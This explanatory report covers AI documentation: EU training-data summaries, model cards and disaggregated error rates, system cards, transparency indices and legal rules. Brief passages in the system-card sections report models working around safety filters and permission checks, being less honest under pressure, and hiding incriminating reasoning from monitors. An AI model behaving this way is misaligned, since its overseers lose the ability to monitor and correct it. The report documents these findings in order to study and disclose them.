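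OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of how a leading company fills in the form. OpenAI completed the summary the day before the model went on the European market.

| Subject | What the template asks for | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three size ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens, the top range |
| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with no link or version |
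| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the kinds of content | "Other", with a general description of partnerships |
| The company's own crawling | The name and behaviour of each crawler, a program that collects web pages | GPTBot, designed to obey websites' instructions not to collect their content |
| Websites crawled | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content | Types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources |
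| User data | The products it came from | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and outside models |

A website owner can learn from the summary which crawler to block in future, but not whether OpenAI has already used their site. The list of domain names is meant to show that.

The form is also vague in places. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges when the group had proposed exact figures for size and composition. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, found that the top range for text covers GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as well as an open model with only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

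### What companies have published

Leading companies published almost nothing until enforcement was close. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, along with a Microsoft document that resembled one, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best was for Apertus, a family of open models built by the Swiss AI Initiative, so a smaller developer can evidently complete the form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

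The number of summaries then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August, according to its post *Enforcement day is here!* (2026). None named the specific websites that the developer had crawled. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the lab believed should have one.

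The tracker grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to act on it. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The highest grades go mostly to small or publicly backed projects, such as Apertus and the French company Pleias. The grades are one group's judgements, and its method treats the template's optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not prove that a company broke the law. A missing list of domain names is more serious, because the template requires one.

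The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does not check individual works, so a photographer will not find out this way whether a company trained its model on a particular picture.

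## How to write and read a model card

The team behind the photo-describing app can learn from a datasheet that its training pictures include few teenagers. Somebody has to test the finished model to find out how many more mistakes it makes on pictures of teenagers, then publish the results, usually in a short public document called a *model card*.

Mitchell designed the model card as something a team could launch, because Google rewarded launches. To write a proper one, a team has to think through the intended use and compare results by race, gender or age, as she had already been urging. But a team gets its launch even if it skimps on the testing.

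### The nine sections

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a one- to two-page card with nine sections. Each section should help a reader make a decision.

| Section | What the developer records | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, and whom to contact | Is this the version we have, and who should hear about a fault? |
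| Intended use | The tasks and users it is for, and out-of-scope uses | Does our product fall within these limits? |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance | Whom and what do we need to test? |
| Metrics | Which errors the developer measured, and why | Are these the errors that would hurt our users? |
| Evaluation data | The test sets and the reasons for choosing them | Do the results apply to the people we serve? |
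| Training data | The same detail if possible, or at least the mix of groups | Where should we expect weak results? |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Is the model good enough for every group? |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and mitigations | Which harms still need a safeguard? |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups and further tests | What should we check ourselves before release? |

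Specific entries are the most useful. Mitchell and colleagues say the developer of a plant recogniser should state whether it covers the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest. For out-of-scope uses, they give the example of a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens. A team that has filled in Mitchell's foresight chart already has much of this material. For the photo-describing app, the team could write "not for reading doses on medicine labels".

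The factors section covers groups of people, equipment such as camera lenses, and conditions such as poor light or humidity, all of which can change the results. The developer lists the factors that could plausibly matter, then the ones they tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. A reader short of time should start with that difference, because it shows which plausible factors the developer didn't test.

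A test set that matches the expected users may be too easy. For a model built for one workplace, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second test set of people on whom the model may perform worse, such as children and the elderly. They also want developers to list a harm even when they can't estimate how likely or serious it is, and to note that they can't.

A developer should draft the intended use, factors and metrics sections before running the tests, because after seeing the results it is tempting to report whichever measure turned out best.

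### Testing by group

*Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting test results separately for each group of people or condition instead of as one average. Other industries were slow to do this. Crash testers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

Testing one characteristic at a time can still hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected her claim because the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for the factory were men. A developer who reports results for women and for darker-skinned people, but never for darker-skinned women, can make the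 same mistake.

A model that answers yes or no, such as a smile detector, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A *true positive* (TP) is a smile the model finds, and a *false negative* (FN) is a smile it misses. A *false positive* (FP) is an unsmiling face it labels as smiling, and a *true negative* (TN) is an unsmiling face it labels correctly.

In this invented example, a developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 photographs from each of two groups. Group A has 500 smiling faces and group B has 200. In both groups, the detector misclassifies 10% of the smiling faces and 10% of the unsmiling faces.

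| Measure | Formula | What it means here | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Share of unsmiling faces labelled as smiling | 50/500 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Share of smiling faces missed | 50/500 = 10% | 20/200 = 10% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP ÷ (FP + TP) | Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong | 50/500 = 10% | 80/260 = 31% |

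When the app reports a smile, it is wrong almost a third of the time in group B, compared with a tenth of the time in group A. This matters to a blind user, who hears only the app's verdict. Anyone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the model treats the groups equally, because accuracy is 90% in both. The detector is no worse at recognising expressions in group B, but that group has fewer smiling faces and more unsmiling ones, so a larger share of its reported smiles are wrong.

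Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these rates. If p is the share of the group that is smiling, then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

When p differs between two groups, a model that makes any false positives can't have the same three rates for both groups. To bring group B's false discovery rate down to 10% without missing more smiles, the developer would have to cut that group's false positive rate to 2.5%, a quarter of group A's.

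The equation helps explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk score. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, so equally reliable scores had to produce unequal error rates.

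A developer has to decide which errors matter most for the intended use. In a surveillance system, the operators may want to miss nobody, while the people they watch want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized.

Error rates are less certain when they are measured on small groups. If a model makes 10 errors on 100 images, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests.) With 100 errors on 1,000 images, the interval narrows to between 8.3% and 12.0%.

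An error rate is often calculated from only part of a group. If only 20 of the 100 people are smiling and the model misses two of them, its measured false negative rate is 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Developers should print the number of images used to calculate each rate beside it, especially for combinations such as older women, which have fewer images.

### Two real cards

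Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how the format works. The first is for a smile detector trained on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. The detector's intended uses include describing details of pictures to people who are blind, so the team behind the photo-describing app could reasonably consider using it.

The detector had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so it was more often wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling. It also had a higher false negative rate for men as a whole, which means it missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience. They thought it would be most useful where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an app that picks out "fun moments" from an album.

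It matters little if an album app picks a few dull pictures of somebody's grandfather. But a blind user who hears that her grandfather is smiling can't easily check, so the photo app's team should improve the model first or have the app sound less certain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on pictures of older men. Before trying that, the team should look up the false positive rate for older men, which is also on the card. If that rate is no higher than for everyone else, older men may smile less in the pictures, like the people in group B.

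The same card includes a warning against using the model to detect emotions. The people who labelled the photographs recorded whether a face seemed to be smiling and had no way of knowing how the person felt, so the app could label a face "smiling" but shouldn't label it "happy".

The second card is for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate discussions. Early on, it gave high scores to harmless remarks that mentioned gay people. The technology site Engadget found that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, according to Fortune (2017). In slides from Jigsaw, a sentence announcing the start of a gay and lesbian film festival scored 0.82.

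The classifier had done well in Jigsaw's tests before users found the problem. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a second audit of the training data found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. A classifier trained on those labels could easily learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

Mitchell and colleagues compared versions 1 and 5 of the classifier on template sentences filled in with different identity terms. For each term, they measured how well the classifier separated toxic comments from harmless ones, with comments about other groups included for comparison. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". After Jigsaw worked to reduce the bias, version 5 performed more equally across the terms.

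The results for version 1 would have given a publisher good reason not to let the software remove comments without human review, because it would have removed gay readers' comments for mentioning that they are gay. The card rules out fully automated moderation. Version 5 looks like a better assistant for human moderators, but the evidence is narrow because the invented sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* later reported a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. Texts containing "as a Black person" or "as a gay" were still much more likely to be rated toxic than equivalent texts with other adjectives.

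Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams could catch such biases earlier if every launch came with a model card. That is plausible, but only if someone thinks to include identity terms among the card's factors.

### How developers fill in their cards

Most developers who publish a card leave out the parts an ethics team needs. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 42.8% of the models on the site had a card, though these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

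| Section | Completed, all cards | Completed, 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers who gave test results tended to report a single figure for the whole test set, which defeats much of the purpose of the format. Only 8.1% of the completed sections on uses covered misuse or out-of-scope uses. Software had apparently written about 85% of the environmental sections. That works for carbon emissions, which a program can calculate, but a person has to decide which groups to test.

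Popular models now nearly always have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, and about three-quarters of the 500 had safety-specific fields. Within this group, the more popular models did not have fuller safety documentation. The amount depended much more on the developer, with Meta and Google including more than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

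The technical parts remain the strongest. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and out-of-scope uses, often superficially. Developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so readers comparing two models may have to search for the matching sections.

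The rest of the site looks worse. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 cards in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Developers had left the template's request for risk information unanswered in 52,983 cards. Some copying is reasonable, because a model adapted from another may inherit its faults, but the adaptation can also introduce new ones.

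Rao and colleagues also compared the risks developers described in model cards with incidents in a database of news reports. Malicious use, such as fraud, accounted for more than 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the risks in the cards. Bias and toxic content made up 27% of the recorded harms and 44% of the risks in the cards. News reports are an imperfect sample of harm, but the gap suggests that developers focus on model failures and overlook deliberate misuse of models that work as intended.

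Two experiments looked at how to get better cards. In the first, Liang and colleagues tested whether a detailed card attracts users, which would give developers a reason to write one. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models.

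In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29.0%, with a confidence interval of 10.6% to 47.5%. In the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. Because the results are mixed, a developer can't count on a card to bring in users. Downloads also don't measure whether people used the models more safely. A developer can describe a model in 40 minutes, but needs longer to test how well it works for different groups.

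The second experiment prompted people while they worked. Before running it, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues rated the documentation of 132 models, 102 of which had model cards (*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, 2023). Only 32% described when not to use the model, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% gave measurements of an ethical problem or explained how the developer had reduced one.

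They then built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software that data scientists write code in. It displays the card's sections beside the code, with descriptions and examples, and warns the writer about empty sections before export. Sixteen people worked on a model and its incomplete card, eight of them with DocML. Three of those eight added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race, while none of the others did.

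This is weak evidence for the tool. If DocML made no difference, all three people would still end up in the DocML group about one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using the tool until the end of the second task. The tool didn't make the cards more accurate either. The researchers had left three mismatches between the card and the code for participants to find, and most people in both groups fixed only one.

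### How cards mislead

Readers can mistake a disclaimer for a finding. Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' study, about 89% of the completed limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Chae and colleagues object to warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" when the developer does not explain what they tested or how the model failed. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that some developers advised others to take "appropriate" measures without specifying any.

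Nvidia did much better with its card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces in images. As Bhat and colleagues describe, the company warned that the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden, or in dark photographs. A product team can act on this warning, for example by rejecting dark photographs. Another company dealt with bias by noting that it had left demographic data out of its model. This doesn't show that the model is fair, because other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for race.

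Readers can also overlook a group that nobody labelled. The smile detector's results cover age and gender because CelebA has labels for them. CelebA has none for race or skin type, despite Gebru's findings on darker skin. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the caveats, but someone who looks only at the charts will miss it.

Adding the labels is difficult because an annotator who guesses a person's race from a photograph may be wrong and may intrude on that person's privacy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people have chosen for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. They also advise involving privacy and legal experts. A developer who can't obtain suitable labels should name the missing groups beside the results.

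Cards also go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to update the card with every release, because the toxicity classifier had changed so much between versions 1 and 5. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw published model cards but retrained the classifier without publishing a change log or letting users stay on a fixed version.

They describe how other researchers ran a standard set of prompts through a later version of the classifier. It labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. A website that had chosen its cut-off score using the old results could have ended up with quite different moderation without changing any settings. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able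 to repeat the old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders know so much about the classifier's faults partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors.

To keep a model card current, developers should tie it to the release process, so that every new version of the model comes with a date, a version number and new results on its card. Readers should check that the version on the card matches the model they have.

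Even a complete, current card depends on its writer's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues admitted this and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. A developer can mislead without lying, for instance by choosing a flattering cut-off score or leaving out the group with the worst results. In the survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), people who use shared models reported results that differed from the published claims. Of these users, 31.6% named incomplete or unclear documentation among their three main risks, compared with 18.0% of model producers.

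Mitchell and colleagues therefore see model cards as one tool among several, alongside outside audits, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and ways for users to report problems. A product team should at least repeat the most important tests on data from its own users. For the photo-describing app, that means pictures taken by blind people, which may be badly lit and off-centre.

Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to accompany a model only "after careful review" had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks, so a finished card does not mean the model has been approved. A team in a hurry may treat the card as the review, particularly if publishing it counts as a launch. The ethics team can make this harder by asking for a draft before the release decision, when a missing test result can still delay the launch.

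## How general-purpose models are documented in system cards

A model card for a smile detector can fit on two pages because the model does one job. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra write software, answer health questions and operate computers. Because these models have no single intended use, it isn't obvious which groups, errors and test sets their developers should report. The developers instead publish a *system card*, a long release document covering capability tests, safety tests and safeguards.

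### Why the model card was too short

A language model's score depends partly on how the tester words the request and whether the prompt includes worked examples. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out that the model card template predates such models. It includes no instruction to link each ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method. It has a section for ethical considerations but none dedicated to safety tests and risk assessments.

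Companies also add safeguards to their models, such as filters, instructions and account checks. A model that is dangerous with one set of safeguards may be acceptable with another. Anthropic, for example, offers the same model under two names. Claude Fable is for everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is for organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. A card for the model alone would leave out the safeguards that distinguish the two products.

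OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and compared answers from an early version of the model with those from the launch version. Anthropic's card of June 2026 was 319 pages long. OpenAI called its card for GPT-5.6 "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment, which is a broader aim than telling a buyer what a model is fit for.

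### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September and has more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some.

About 40 pages of the *capability tests* cover useful skills such as programming, science and office work. Anthropic also tests for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. It judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

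The *safety tests* measure what the model does when someone asks for something harmful, and how it behaves when working alone. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests.

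In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but they would apply equally to a reassuring score. A company that sets aside an alarming result for these reasons should have a better test ready for the next release.

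The main safeguards are classifiers, programs that block exchanges on dangerous subjects. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin while it improves them. They block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, another current model. Testers of the safeguards found no bypass that Anthropic would rate as critical.

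Readers have to infer the reason for release from these judgements. Anthropic considered the catastrophic risks low enough and the safeguards strong enough for general access to Fable. In its announcement of the next versions, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic states that the safeguards against misuse allow it to offer Fable to all users. Neither the card's summary nor this statement weighs benefits against harms, which Mitchell and colleagues expected a review to do before anyone published a model card. The summary also omits who made the decision and which result would have stopped the release.

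### What the longer format gained and lost

| Subject | Model card template | Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and out-of-scope uses | A section listing both | A separate usage policy with banned uses and conditions for high-risk ones |
| Results by group | Error rates for each group and for combinations of groups | A bias benchmark, a test of political even-handedness and scores by language |
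| Training data | As much detail as for the test data, if possible | A few paragraphs on the kinds of source and the web crawler |
| Deliberate misuse | One possible entry under ethical considerations | Tests of harmful requests, cyberattacks and influence campaigns |
| Acting as an agent | No dedicated place | Tests of hidden instructions, unauthorised actions and deception |
| Safeguards | A list of mitigations | Tests of what they block and how easily people get round them |

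System cards devote whole chapters to misuse, which developers of ordinary model cards tend to overlook. Companies also use them to publish unflattering findings that a buyer would not learn from accuracy scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there, which makes it harder to monitor.

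But system cards contain much less about which groups of users get worse results. Anthropic devotes about 49 pages to assessing how the model behaves when it acts on its own, and about seven to bias and election integrity combined. The bias benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. It doesn't measure whether the model gives worse medical answers to older users or misreads one group's dialect. Age is a partial exception, since OpenAI reports six kinds of safety test for users under 18.

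Restoring full results by group would be difficult, because nobody can test every group on every task and a developer often doesn't know who is using the model. A company can still compare results for different kinds of user in a few common, high-stakes uses, such as health questions.

A usage policy is also a poor substitute for a list of out-of-scope uses, because it covers what people may not do rather than what the model does badly. If the team behind the photo-describing app considers replacing its own model with Claude, it can't learn from Anthropic's ban on weapons development whether Claude can read the dose on a crumpled label. The system card's section headings for image tests cover subjects such as charts, computer-aided design and operating a computer, but not photos taken by blind people. The team should write a short model card for the app itself, because a product built on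 a general-purpose model has a specific intended use.

Readers have to check which version of a model each number describes. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model without the safeguards it has in ChatGPT, to see whether the underlying behaviour was good enough. It also chose difficult cases and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Anthropic tests Mythos in some sections and Fable in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, put the wrong model's name on figures in three sections, which the company corrected two days later.

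OpenAI keeps a change log too. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had set up the test wrongly. A team that had already chosen the model for a health product would need to check the log to see the correction. OpenAI also documents related models in appendices and addenda. According to its *Deployment safety* page, the documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the Astra card.

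Few people will read a whole system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skipped material that he thought the card had to include "in case something goes wrong" but that looked as expected. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's 319-page June card, also skips parts because the card is so long. Both reviews are by people who read system cards regularly. A product manager with a week to choose a model will probably stop at the summary, so the company should put the worst findings there, as Anthropic did with several of its own.

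### How complete the documents are

The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score companies on 100 indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

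Greater secrecy may not explain all of the fall, because the researchers also changed some of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM's score is evidence that a company can meet nearly all of the criteria if it wants to. The large American developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that a middling score is enough to avoid embarrassment and that companies gain nothing by leading.

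In the AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues qualitatively compared the documents for five leading models. OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-5 were the most extensive and included work by several outside groups. Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 was the most detailed, ranging from cyberattack exercises to studies of the model's internal workings. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety. xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge, and Meta's documents for Llama 4 on environmental footprint, safeguards and fine-tuning.

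They then scored 50 models automatically, for less than $3 in total. For each topic, software searched the web for public documentation, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Safety evaluation counted for 25% of the total score, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks for 20%, and bias tests and out-of-scope uses for 3% each.

Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, but most providers scored below 60%. The largest gap was in deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

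xAI's scores of 80% in one study and 14 out of 100 in the other can't both describe its general openness. The Atlas gives a company credit for writing about a subject in detail, and its weights favour the safety subjects that xAI wrote about. The Index includes many questions about data, computing power and use, where xAI disclosed little. Mamirov and colleagues' method is also rough in places, since they refer to 23 subsections but list 36. The Atlas is useful for finding missing topics, but a high score is no evidence that the tests were good.

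Neither study measures whether a company thought carefully about misuse before choosing its tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A long card may therefore describe thorough tests but leave out some kinds of misuse.

### When cards arrive late

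A company that uses a system card to decide whether to release a model needs the card's contents before the release. The card's publication date is one of the few clues outsiders have about whether the contents were ready by then.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, although it had promised three times to publish such safety reports. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish one for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report would cover dangerous capabilities, limits on appropriate use, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

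Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It also told the technology site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the first card in mid-April, about three weeks after launch, and critics complained that the card contained little detail on safety.

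Outsiders had only Google's word that it had done the tests on time. It may well have, since a company can finish its review and be slow to write it up. Calling the release experimental was a weak defence, because a bad answer does the same damage under any label, and Google had already opened the model to free users of its Gemini app.

Other companies had similar lapses that year. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. It released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Meta issued a report for Llama 4, but critics found it short and lacking in detail.

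OpenAI published the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it released each model. Same-day publication is better for users, but outsiders still can't comment before the decision to release the model. Risk can also begin before public release. OpenAI's rules required safeguards for Astra when only its staff were using it, because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

Dates from before a release are better evidence that a finding reached developers in time for them to act on it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a timeline of the biosecurity group's work for OpenAI. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated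 versions, which refused every such request on retesting. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a second layer of protection.

### What the law requires

Promises like Google's were voluntary, but by December 2026 the European Union and California both had binding rules on documenting models. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers both sets of rules. The EU's rules come from the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one accepted way to meet them. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with the Act.

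| Document | Who sees it | What the company must explain about its decision to release |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form (EU code, transparency chapter) | The EU's AI Office on request; companies that build on the model receive part of it | Nothing directly, though the form covers intended uses and the main design choices |
| Model Report (EU code, safety and security chapter) | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Why the remaining risks are acceptable, what would undermine that reasoning, and how the company reached its decision |
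| Transparency report (California's SB 53) | The public | No reason for the decision, but large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results |

The Model Documentation Form is mostly a technical record, which a company must keep up to date. The Model Report comes closest to a justification, and applies only to the most capable models, which the EU AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale. The AI Office can now enforce these duties, but most of what companies tell it will stay confidential, so a customer may never read the reasoning.

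California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models, which the act defines by the computing power used in training, must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. The report includes the model's intended uses, restrictions on use, supported languages and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a system card. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, which is small for the larger developers.

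Large developers must also publish a general framework that covers how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A reader in California can learn how a company says it makes these decisions, but not why it approved a particular model. A late card like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would now be a legal problem. But the act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might again argue that a release is "experimental".

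Both regimes focus on catastrophic harm. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that gives worse advice to one group of patients could hurt many people, one at a time, without reaching that threshold, so an ethics team can't rely on the legal minimum to ensure that system cards cover such harms.

### Documents that record the decision

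Dhar and colleagues propose the EvalCard, a much shorter template that fits on about a page. They designed it after reviewing 68 papers on how developers report test results. It lists the languages and kinds of input tested, each benchmark with its scoring method and prompt, safety results, and assessments by outsiders. They also want developers to name a team that answers challenges to the results, and to set public deadlines for its replies.

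The format makes gaps easy to see. In the example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, Dhar and colleagues listed 63 languages and 11 capability results, but wrote "N.A" in every field for safety and outside assessment. A reader could take an hour to learn this from scattered documents. But the template has no field for the release decision, so a team could complete it without explaining why it released the model.

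Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, include the decision. Their cards are for teams that use a language model for one task, such as writing a report. The team lists the qualities that matter and has a second model, human experts or both score the results. If it uses both, it releases the system only when four conditions hold:

- the model judge's average score reaches a set threshold;
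- the human average reaches its own threshold;
- the model judge's score on every quality reaches the minimum for that quality;
- the human score on every quality does too.

The last two conditions prevent a good average from hiding a serious weakness, as results by group do in a model card. The team should choose the thresholds, like the metrics in a model card, before seeing any scores. The team writes a card for every version, including those it abandons, recording the scores, the decision and the reason. Anyone who proposes a similar design a year later can then look up why the earlier one failed.

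Komarla and Szymanski tried this at Redo.io, a legal nonprofit that Komarla founded. Its system drafts reports on racial disparities in sentencing for use in California courts. The second version averaged 0.92 out of 1 from the model judge and 0.88 from three experts. But it scored only 0.74 and 0.76, respectively, for comparing statistical methods that disagree, and the experts' ratings were barely more consistent than chance. The team decided to revise the system instead of releasing it. They admit that they broke one of their own rules by not setting minimum scores in advance.

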